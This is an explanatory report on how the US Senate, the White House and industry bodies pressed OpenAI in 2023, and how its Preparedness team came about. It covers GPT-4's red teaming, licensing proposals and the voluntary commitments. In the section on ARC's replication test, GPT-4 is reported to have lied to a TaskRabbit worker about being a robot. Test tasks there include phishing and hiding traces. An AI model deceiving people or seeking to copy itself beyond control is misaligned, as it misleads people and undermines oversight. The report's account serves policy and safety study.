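# Government and industry pressure on OpenAI in 2023 and the creation of its Preparedness team

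## OpenAI's safety work before the Preparedness team

On 26 October 2023 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced a new team, Preparedness, to evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. In the preceding five months the US Senate had questioned OpenAI's chief executive, the White House had obtained safety pledges from the company, a rival had published rules for pausing its own work if its models became too dangerous, and the British government had asked to see OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI had tested a model for many of the same dangers before any of this began, and it already had a board to approve releases. So although the timing suggests that outside pressure produced the team, that pressure can explain at most what changed after the spring of 2023.

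### The company in early 2023

OpenAI, founded in 2015, says its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits everyone. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), described an unusual structure in which a nonprofit controls a for-profit subsidiary, a legal cap limits what investors and employees can earn, and the directors owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft invested in 2019 and 2021 and announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. It had no seat on the board, but it was the only outside company with copies of OpenAI's most powerful models.

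ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and within six months was, in Altman's words, "a household name". GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the top tenth of test takers, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. GPT-4 was the obvious example that spring of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones. (The exact wording differs between the documents of 2023.)

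The Federation of American Scientists noted in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* that the leading laboratories were mostly free to decide for themselves whether such a model was safe enough to release. OpenAI's choices under these conditions are the baseline for comparison with events later in the year.

### Testing GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it to the public. It described those months in a "system card", an account of a model's risks and safeguards, included in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), called the card "unusually explicit".

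Much of the work was red teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harm. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, in fields from law and education to biological and nuclear risk. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, in the Financial Times. Each tester had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most were paid about $100 an hour. For fifty people, that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours of testing, and the upper figure is about one person's working year. OpenAI's own staff did further testing, but the outside effort was small for a product that millions of people would soon use.

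Part of the red team worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, and a typical CBRN question is whether a chatbot could help someone without scientific training plan a chemical attack. In one such test, red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model could make obscure public information easier to find and understand, but that access to it was not enough to produce a weapon, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory equipment. The model's answers were often vague or wrong, especially the longer ones. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way.

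One result looks worse in the press than in OpenAI's account. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent and, after connecting the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, to find somewhere to have the compound made. OpenAI reported that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The two accounts may describe different things, because proposing a compound falls far short of producing a working substance, and OpenAI discussed GPT-4 with added tools separately, using a harmless leukaemia drug as its example. Still, someone who read only the system card would not have guessed that a tester had got as far as White said he did.

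OpenAI then trained the model to refuse many such requests, and several testers told Murgia that its answers became much safer over the period. The company acknowledged that the red teaming did not comprehensively evaluate all possible risks, that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding testers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

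OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work before the launch partly because of the danger that developers would race each other and let safety standards fall. It recruited forecasters with strong track records to predict how different ways of releasing the model would affect this danger. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, but OpenAI launched the model in March 2023. That decision may have been reasonable, but it was a matter of judgement, because OpenAI had published no rule in advance for which test results or forecasts would hold a model back.

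#### The self-replication test

The most unusual evaluation came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. ARC tested for autonomous replication: a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. A model that could rent a server with money it had earned, install a copy of itself there and carry on after its developer shut down the original would have this ability. (Later documents often speak of autonomous replication and adaptation.)

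ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for using a language model, could make more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to stop. It broke the problem into tasks such as setting up an open-source language model on a new server, carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding its traces. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

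That exchange became famous, but overall ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC had no access to the version OpenAI eventually released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. It also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). In March OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge the released model. In its October submission to the British government, OpenAI (2023) omitted this caveat. It repeated that ARC had run preliminary experiments on early versions, and said ARC had concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to replicate on its own.

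### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, helped decide how to respond to test findings for the strongest models. Either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold, which OpenAI did not disclose. GPT-4 was the first model above that threshold.

In the same October submission, OpenAI compared the board with a responsible scaling policy, a company's published rule that sets the safeguards, or the pause, required at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI wrote that the board shared some features with such policies, including a focus on the most capable systems and an emphasis on adversarial testing. However, the board dealt only with deployment and had no say over whether to train a model. OpenAI also wrote that it had learned "valuable lessons" from the GPT-4 review and would use them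 in its new policy, but it did not say what they were.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. According to the same summary, Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, adds that the test ran through Microsoft's Bing in 2022 and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

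Former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell confirmed the Indian deployment in testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology grew more powerful. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same case that Altman had once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

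Some of this evidence comes from people in dispute with Altman or from a hostile lawsuit, and the accounts may share sources, but they agree about the Indian test. The public didn't learn that the test had bypassed the board until after 2023, so the bypass can hardly have added to that year's outside pressure. Inside the company, it was a reason to want a firmer process, independent of any pressure from the Senate or the White House.

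### Three safety teams

By the end of October 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams:

- Safety Systems works on the safe deployment of current models and on preventing their misuse; it took shape in 2023, after the launch of GPT-4.
- Superalignment, announced on 5 July 2023, worked on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, which means making them act as people intend.
- Preparedness, announced on 26 October 2023, deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

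The Safety Systems team's starting date is the least certain. Lilian Weng, who led the team until 2024, recalled when she left OpenAI that the company had asked her after GPT-4 to bring its safety systems work together under one team. Much of that work predated the team. The work covers everyday problems, and *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* gives the examples of protecting users' privacy and keeping models from giving false information.

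The Superalignment team worked on a more distant problem, superintelligence, which does not yet exist. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, The Next Web reported. The news site OODA Loop places Preparedness, led by the MIT professor Aleksander Madry, between Superalignment and the team that handles the faults of today's chatbots. Preparedness focuses on what the next few models might help someone do.

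Preparedness was the third step in a reorganisation that began in the spring. OpenAI announced Superalignment sixteen days before it made its pledges at the White House. The pledges may already have been under discussion by then, but they do not easily explain why OpenAI was setting up safety teams before it signed them.

### Events from March to December 2023

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and describes its safety testing |
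| 4 May | Altman and other AI executives meet Vice President Harris at the White House |
| 16 May | Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee and proposes licensing for the most capable models |
| 5 July | OpenAI announces Superalignment |
| 21 July | Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, make eight voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 26 July | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety |
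| 19 September | Anthropic, a rival developer, publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 September | ARC's evaluations team publishes a general case for responsible scaling policies |
| Autumn | The UK government asks leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit |
| 25 October | The Frontier Model Forum names its first executive director and announces a research fund |
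| 26 October | OpenAI announces Preparedness; its submission for the UK summit bears the same date |
| 27 October | The UK government publishes its own paper on safety practices for frontier AI |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 17 November | OpenAI's directors remove Altman, who returns within days |
| 18 December | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |

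The events in the last two entries happened too late to have caused the team's creation, but they are relevant to what became of it. Fortune (2024) noted that Sutskever joined the directors who moved against Altman only a few months after Superalignment started. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that the written policy that followed in December gave the directors power to reverse safety decisions.

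### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence can help show how far the outside events explain when Preparedness appeared and what form it took: timing, the company's stated reasons, overlap of content, and comparison with other companies.

Nothing that happened in November can explain an announcement in October, but the fact that an event came shortly before the announcement is only weak evidence that it was a cause. So much happened within a few months that the team was bound to follow closely on something, and OpenAI must have begun planning it some time before the announcement. The reasons OpenAI gave are more direct evidence, but a company writing to a government about its promises has an interest in presenting its plans as fulfilling them.

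The Preparedness team was to track cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, persuasion and autonomous replication. Outside bodies were asking about several of these risks by the autumn, but OpenAI had examined all four in GPT-4 before the first hearing. Its red teamers had also tested the model's skill at propaganda and its use in hacking. The shared list of risks is therefore weak evidence that outside pressure shaped the team's work. Stronger evidence would be outside requests for things OpenAI lacked in March, such as a standing team for these risks or a published rule tying a test result to a required action.

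Comparing OpenAI with other companies helps to separate external causes from internal ones. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic faced much the same governments in the same months. If they produced similar teams or policies at about the same time, shared pressure becomes a better explanation. Anything OpenAI did that they did not is more likely to have an internal cause.

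## The Senate hearing of May 2023 and the proposal to license AI developers

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows that the chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened the session by playing what sounded like his own voice. ChatGPT had written the remarks, and a voice-cloning program had read them out.

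Altman came to the hearing to ask for regulation. Dick Durbin, the chair of the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for it. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that opened with Altman's call for government intervention. The hearing was therefore an odd kind of pressure, and judging whether it pushed OpenAI towards the Preparedness team requires separating what the senators demanded from what Altman had already offered.

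### The three proposals

In his written testimony, Altman made three proposals. The first was that companies working on the most powerful models should have to meet safety requirements, including testing their models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. To enforce this, he suggested that the government consider either licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", without choosing between the two. Licensing would require developers to get government permission to build or release such a model, while registration would only require them to tell the government about it.

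He then proposed that experts and organisations of many kinds work together to write the safety standards and the rules on testing, disclosure and outside checks, and update them regularly as the technology changed. Finally, he asked policymakers to consider how licensing could work across borders, perhaps with an intergovernmental body to oversee it. At the hearing he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

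In another passage, Altman wrote that OpenAI was investing in better evaluations for more powerful models, including tests for capabilities that could seriously destabilise public safety and national security, so that it could develop safeguards before release. This closely resembles the work OpenAI gave its Preparedness team five months later. Altman had good reason to make OpenAI's plans look good to the Senate, but he had put this plan in writing before senators questioned him at the hearing.

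### Making the proposal concrete

According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license any new plant. He asked whether OpenAI's tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham then proposed an agency that could also revoke a licence, putting the company out of business. Altman replied that the agency should clearly have that power.

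John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman gave him:

1. a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence;
2. safety standards built on dangerous-capability evaluations, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape "into the wild";
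3. audits by independent experts, who would judge whether a model met the standards.

The Alignment Research Center had already tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself. Altman now proposed that the law bar the release of any model that failed such a test.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would have to define what it regulated. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was an amount of compute, the computing power that goes into a model. He said this threshold would have to change, and in particular fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, which he thought harder but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he named a model that can manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and a model that can help create novel biological agents. Both fall within the risks that OpenAI later assigned to Preparedness.

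Altman preferred a threshold based on capabilities, but a developer can test these only once a model exists, whereas it can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it. A threshold based purely on capabilities therefore works for a licence to release a model but works badly for a licence to train one, unless someone can forecast the model's capabilities.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology. Altman answered that he wanted licensing as AI approached artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. He said getting there might take a long time.

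Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus, who had signed the letter, said about 27,000 people had signed it. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he rejected a pause of a set length. He said the important things were audits, red teaming and safety standards that a model has to pass before training. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and would need to stop.

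When Hawley questioned him, Altman publicly endorsed a safety standard for training while under oath, though the idea did not originate with Hawley's question. Such a standard went further than anything OpenAI had in place, since the Deployment Safety Board ruled only on releases.

Most of the senators were more concerned with elections, copyright, local news, privacy and children than with catastrophic risk. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but took it to be about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear. Near the end, Altman said it was appropriate that the hearing had spent most of its time on current risks, but asked that people also spend time on how to confront more capable systems. Kennedy had raised the possibility of AI killing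 everyone, and Blumenthal agreed that greater dangers might be closer than people appreciated, but Altman generally showed more concern about catastrophic risk than his questioners did. If OpenAI had followed the senators' priorities, it would have had more reason to expand its work on misinformation and child safety than to create a team for catastrophic risks.

### The positions of IBM and Marcus

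Montgomery wanted the government to regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone, an approach IBM calls "precision regulation". The law would have to define the uses that pose the greatest risks to people and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, publish or attest to assessments of the system's effects, such as tests for bias. An algorithm that spreads information about elections would face strict rules, whatever its size.

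When Graham asked whether the United States needed a new agency, Montgomery said she did not think so, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. She allowed that some tools might need a licence. She later agreed with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that those regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that one could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

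Hirono raised the main objection to IBM's approach, that rules based on how AI is used are hard to apply to a product with no fixed use. The same chatbot can write a joke or a fraudulent message to voters. Altman's proposal concerned the model for the same reason. A list of high-risk uses would do little to stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon from a general chatbot, because nobody sold the chatbot for that purpose.

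Marcus wanted stricter controls than either company did. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. A developer would have to make a "safety case", an argument with evidence that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. Qualified outside scientists would examine it before the system reached about 100 million people. A monitoring agency would then track the product after release and could recall it. Marcus suggested releasing systems to one million or ten million people first, so that problems would appear while they were still small. He also wanted public money for safety research and, eventually, an international agency.

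Marcus's plan differed from Altman's partly in timing. Marcus wanted reviews to start with the kind of product developers were already releasing, while Altman would have begun with models that did not yet exist. Marcus's example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model write code and use the internet. Outsiders had built it within weeks of OpenAI releasing a way to connect ChatGPT to other services. Marcus thought the developer of such a product should have to satisfy an outside agency about its cybersecurity risks before releasing it. He was also blunter about the companies. In his opening statement, he described their preferred plan as "trust us" and asked why anyone should, given the sums of money at stake and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft.

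### OpenAI's written answers

After the hearing, several senators sent further questions. Following up on Altman's testimony, Kennedy asked for a list of the dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI used and a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before release. Altman replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023).

Altman answered the first question by enclosing the GPT-4 system card. He had no list to give in answer to the second, but he described two levels of review. A safety board, presumably the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed models likely to have much greater and newer capabilities than earlier ones, and could order further analysis. Models similar to released ones did not go to the board, though staff might still evaluate them. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of outputs in a risk category that a model should refuse. At other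 times it asked whether its understanding of the risks had "converged", meaning that further testing and expert advice no longer changed that understanding much. Altman called this a snapshot of a process that OpenAI was constantly refining, and said the company intended to publish more about it.

This exchange is the best evidence connected with the hearing that outsiders asked OpenAI for something it lacked. A list of tests with pass marks is roughly what a responsible scaling policy contains, and OpenAI did not have one in June 2023. But Kennedy had taken the idea from Altman, who had told him in May that the law should require such tests, so Kennedy was in effect asking whether OpenAI already did what it recommended for everyone.

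In his answers, Altman also narrowed the licensing proposal. He now supported registration, disclosure and licensing only for future models that would probably surpass those already shown to be safe. Licence holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt the best available security. He listed two unsolved problems: how to define these models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. In the meantime, he saw a role for voluntary commitments by companies to test models before release and mark AI-generated content. Blumenthal had invited such commitments at the start of the hearing, when he said the industry did not have to wait for Congress.

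### How licensing would work

OpenAI staff helped write a much fuller version of the proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published that July. The paper had 24 authors from research institutes, universities, a law firm and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, and two of these, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were among the six main contributors. According to a note on the first page, authorship did not mean endorsement by anyone's employer.

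"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks.) The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the paper proposed come before anyone knows what a model can do. According to the paper, models then in use did not seem to have such capabilities, but it was prudent to assume that the next generation might. Its examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control by deception.

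"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would work poorly. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. A developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. And models can spread quickly, through theft or open release, to people who will remove the safeguards.

"Frontier AI Regulation" sets out three ways of getting developers to comply with safety standards, from least to most strict. Companies could regulate themselves, which the paper describes as useful but unlikely to be enough. A public authority could punish violations with publicity, fines or exclusion from the market. Or the government could require a licence in advance, which is the only option that can stop a dangerous release before it happens.

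Anderljung and colleagues described licences at two stages. For a development licence, a company about to train a frontier model might have to show that it could protect the model from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and had assessed the risks of the training run. They wanted this early check because someone can steal a model before its release, and because companies use new models internally and have paid testers try them before the public sees them. Licences at this stage are less common in other industries, but Anderljung and colleagues found precedents in the United States' special certificates for experimental aircraft and its federal controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

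The deployment licence would resemble drug approval. The company would have to test whether the finished model had dangerous capabilities and how well people could control it, and let outside experts examine it. Depending on the results, the company would be allowed to release the model freely, allowed to release it only with safeguards, or barred from releasing it. If new evidence of danger appeared after release, the company would have to repeat the assessment. A company that stopped meeting the standards could lose the licence.

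The paper was more cautious about timing than Altman had sounded with Graham. It argued that licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures seemed inadequate, and it warned that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 might be excessive. It also conceded that nobody yet had a full set of reliable tests for dangerous capabilities. Without such tests, a regulator would have little basis for granting or refusing a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise noted that licensing AI developers would first require definitions. Later legal scholarship examined whether licensing was feasible, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists studies of the question by Guha and colleagues, Smith and Carpenter.

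Altman's June letter and the July paper have nearly the same sentence about licensing, naming air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking in the same order. Most likely, the same people at OpenAI worked on both. The paper had many authors, who also held a workshop on a draft, so it must have taken some time and may well have been started before the hearing. That would fit Altman's remark to Graham that OpenAI had already been calling for licences.

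It also suggests one way licensing could have led to a team like Preparedness. A company that expected to apply for licences would need people to forecast what the next model could do, test it for dangerous capabilities and write the risk assessments. OpenAI did not give this as a reason for creating the team, so it remains a guess. Even if the guess is right, OpenAI had helped to design the rule it expected.

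### Who would gain from licensing

Marcus warned at the hearing that if only large companies could bear the burden of licensing, a scheme that looked like regulation might do little except keep smaller companies out. Blumenthal worried that rules could help "the big guys to get bigger". Hawley expected any agency to end up under the control of the companies it was supposed to watch. He preferred to let people harmed by AI sue its makers, but Marcus replied that such cases could take a decade or more.

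The objection rests on the cost of compliance, which would burden small companies more than large ones. If meeting the conditions of a licence cost $10 million, OpenAI could easily afford it with billions from Microsoft, but a start-up with $20 million in funding would spend half its money before earning anything.

Altman proposed exempting that start-up. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Smaller companies, independent researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules as long as their models stayed below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

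The exemption covers the start-up in the example, but only while it stays small. A company that wants to compete with OpenAI at the frontier has to cross the threshold, and it would then need permission from an agency that OpenAI already knew well. But Altman told Booker that few companies could train frontier models anyway, because of the resources required. If a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, an extra $10 million will rarely decide who can afford one, so the cost of a licence seems a weaker complaint than it first appears.

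The more serious problem is that AI companies could influence the rules. Under Altman's second proposal, experts and organisations from outside government would help write and update the standards. In 2023, a large share of the people who knew how to test frontier models worked for the companies that made them. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to administer the new rules, Altman offered to send him recommendations. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise of their own.

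The proposal would also have placed little burden on OpenAI in the short run, because it applied to models more capable than those of the day and GPT-4 would not have needed a licence. But OpenAI was in the lead and could expect to be among the first to need one for its next model, from an agency with the power to shut it down. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would probably have asked for something less risky to itself. Marcus, who had little reason to flatter Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was plain to anyone sitting next to him.

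In May, licensing was more an offer by OpenAI than a demand on it, whatever Altman's motives were. The senators added publicity and an official record. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both of Massachusetts, later wrote Altman a letter that quoted his testimony about testing before release and publishing the results. The letter cites a June 2024 news report in which OpenAI insiders warned of a reckless race, so this use of the testimony came too late to influence the founding of the Preparedness team.

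### Licensing after the hearing

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley later adopted the idea of licensing AI developers, with changes. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported that they announced an outline for an AI law on 8 September 2023, and that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. The outline began with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the body would be able to audit companies that applied for licences, and people harmed by AI would be able to sue, as Hawley had wanted in May.

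The main change was in who would need a licence. The senators' proposal, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), covered "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It addressed both Altman's concern with powerful models and Montgomery's concern with risky uses, and it included GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. Four days later the subcommittee held another hearing, and the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among the witnesses.

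The framework was arguably the Senate's clearest attempt that year to put pressure on OpenAI, because its proposals went beyond what the company had volunteered. It appeared just under seven weeks before OpenAI announced Preparedness. But it was a short outline with no accompanying bill, so it gave a company little reason to hurry a reorganisation. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as never enacted.

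Altman later turned against the idea. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI systems would be disastrous for America's lead in the technology. He had told Welch in 2023 that an agency might slow American industry enough for China to get ahead, but he treated this then as a risk to manage in designing the agency, rather than a reason to have no approval requirement.

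Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Several would give the government some power over individual models without requiring a licence for each. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years, and reports that one safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

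The closest successor to the 2023 proposal is a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models. Unlike a licensing requirement, a power to block lets a company release its model if the government does nothing, so this approach depends on the government finding the danger in time.

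None of these proposals was close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act before the November elections and that President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Hawley and Blumenthal, still working together, were pressing for a vote on a bill to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They argued in a letter to congressional leaders that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

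## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

The White House could not license AI developers without Congress, but it could ask them for voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly made eight, mostly about testing their models, protecting them from theft and being open about what they can do. Several concern dangers that OpenAI assigned to its Preparedness team three months later. The commitments are therefore a more direct possible cause of the team's creation than the Senate hearing, but only if their wording called for something OpenAI did not already have.

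### From the May meeting to the announcement

The White House made its first public move on 4 May, twelve days before the hearing, when Vice President Harris and senior officials met four company heads: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to the White House (2023) readout, Harris and the officials set out their concerns, and President Biden dropped in to stress that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. The discussion covered openness about AI systems, ways of evaluating their safety, and security against malicious actors, all of which also appear in the July text. The executives promised only to keep engaging with the administration. Harris said afterwards that she looked forward to "follow up in the weeks to come", according to GovCon Wire's *Vice President Kamala Harris, Tech Industry CEOs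 Meet to Discuss AI Safety*.

That follow-up seems to have started quickly. In his written testimony of 16 May, Altman already mentioned steps that OpenAI would announce with the administration. The July pledges also included both commitments he had suggested in his June answers, on testing and on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI therefore had a fair idea of its pledges weeks before making them.

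Press reports suggest that the White House drafted the commitments, but they don't establish how much the companies contributed. On the eve of the announcement, Gulf News reported that the companies would make the pledges at the White House's request, and quoted a draft it called a White House document. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) attributed the result to "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying", without saying who lobbied whom, and added that the White House had consulted 20 other governments. OpenAI's announcement, *Moving AI governance forward*, described a process "coordinated by the White House", which is consistent with the companies having supplied some of the wording. The law firm Kelley Drye remarked that the companies agreed only to what they wanted to agree to, and that other issues may have been dropped during the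 process. None of these accounts names an individual drafter.

The promises may have been narrowed in the companies' favour within about a day of the announcement. Gulf News reported that the draft covered the most powerful existing models as well as more capable future ones, but the final text leaves out the existing ones. However, Gulf News may have paraphrased the draft loosely.

The companies could accept the commitments without much discomfort. A New York Times story, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, called the agreed rules largely "the lowest common denominator". According to the story, the companies wanted to forestall or shape legislation and to show that they were dealing with the technology thoughtfully. The White House wanted to act quickly. Its chief of staff, Jeff Zients, had said in June that regulation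 could be slow and that "we cannot afford to wait a year or two".

### The eight commitments

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups the commitments under three principles.

| Principle | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Safety | 1. To red-team their models, with their own staff and with independent experts |
| Safety | 2. To share information about risks and dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments, and to set up or join a forum for common safety standards |
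| Security | 3. To protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders |
| Security | 4. To reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses |
| Trust | 5. To help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks |
| Trust | 6. To publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and on the results of safety tests |
| Trust | 7. To give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy |
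| Trust | 8. To build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them has the model and can remove its safeguards, so the companies promised to limit access to employees who need it for their jobs. They also promised to keep the weights in a secure environment and run a programme to detect insider threats.

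The red-teaming commitment is the most detailed and the most relevant to Preparedness. For every major public release of a new model within scope, companies must give significant attention to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making it easier to develop or obtain weapons;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software;
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including physical systems it could control;
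- the capacity of models to make copies of themselves;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

OpenAI had examined all of these with GPT-4, at least in a preliminary way. It had also published a system card, much like the reports the sixth commitment describes. The list does not mention persuasion, one of the risks that Preparedness later worked on.

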